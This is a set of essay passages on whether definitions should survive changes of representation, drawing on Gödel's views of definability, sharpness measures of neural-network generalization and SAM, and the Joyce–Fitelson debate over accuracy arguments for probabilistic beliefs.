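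Yet Gödel had rejected constructibility as an account of definability, because we can define sets of whole numbers that we can't prove to be constructible. He also considered ordinal definability, which Kennedy finds similarly robust. The standard axioms of set theory don't settle whether the constructible sets and the ordinal definable sets are the same. If they differ, at most one of the two notions can be the right account of definability, and we can't tell which from invariance alone.

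The dependence that Dinh and colleagues exposed was a real fault in measures of flatness, but correcting it wasn't enough to make flatness a good guide to generalization. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several versions of adaptive sharpness, an invariant measure, on modern networks. For 56 image classifiers, the correlation between sharpness and errors on new images was close to zero or even negative. Sharpness was more closely related to training settings such as the learning rate. In several experiments, sharper networks did consistently better on data unlike the training data. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) also found that on some artificial tasks, networks can generalize perfectly at either flat or sharp minima.

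The test can also give a false alarm if we translate incorrectly. The philosopher James Joyce argued that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability because any that don't are less accurate than some that do, whatever happens. Suppose someone's degree of belief is 1/2 for rain and 1/4 for no rain, which don't add up to 1. If we score a true statement as 1 and a false one as 0, the sum of her squared errors is 0.3125 if it rains and 0.8125 if it doesn't. With degrees of 5/8 and 3/8, the sum would be 0.28125 or 0.78125, which is lower in both cases. Fitelson redescribed the truth values using two other quantities, and when accuracy is measured with those, the original beliefs are more accurate in both cases.

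This reversal assumes that we can calculate someone's estimates of the new quantities by putting her old estimates into the formula. That doesn't always work if the estimates are averages. The average roll of a fair die is 3.5, but the average of the squared roll is about 15.2, not 3.5² = 12.25. If degrees of belief work like averages, Fitelson's translation is mistaken and doesn't count against Joyce. Fitelson thinks the most promising reply is to find some difference of this kind between estimates and predictions, but notes that Joyce explicitly denied that his estimates are averages.

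A definition can be useful even if it really does depend on the representation. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is a training method that looks for the worst small change to the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss there. As *FAM* (2023) points out, SAM's measure of flatness is not invariant. Yet Andriushchenko and colleagues cite several studies in which SAM improved performance on new data, especially for transformer-based image classifiers.

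Researchers disagree about how much such cases count against a definition. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance under rescaling as necessary, though not sufficient, for any measure of flatness that we want to compare with generalization. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) regards it as desirable but not required, partly because rescaling is only one of many redundancies. SAM supports the more lenient view when the aim is to train a good network. Its measure would be misleading for comparing (1, 1) with (10, 0.1), but a training method has to improve the weights it is given, and these may rarely be so unbalanced.
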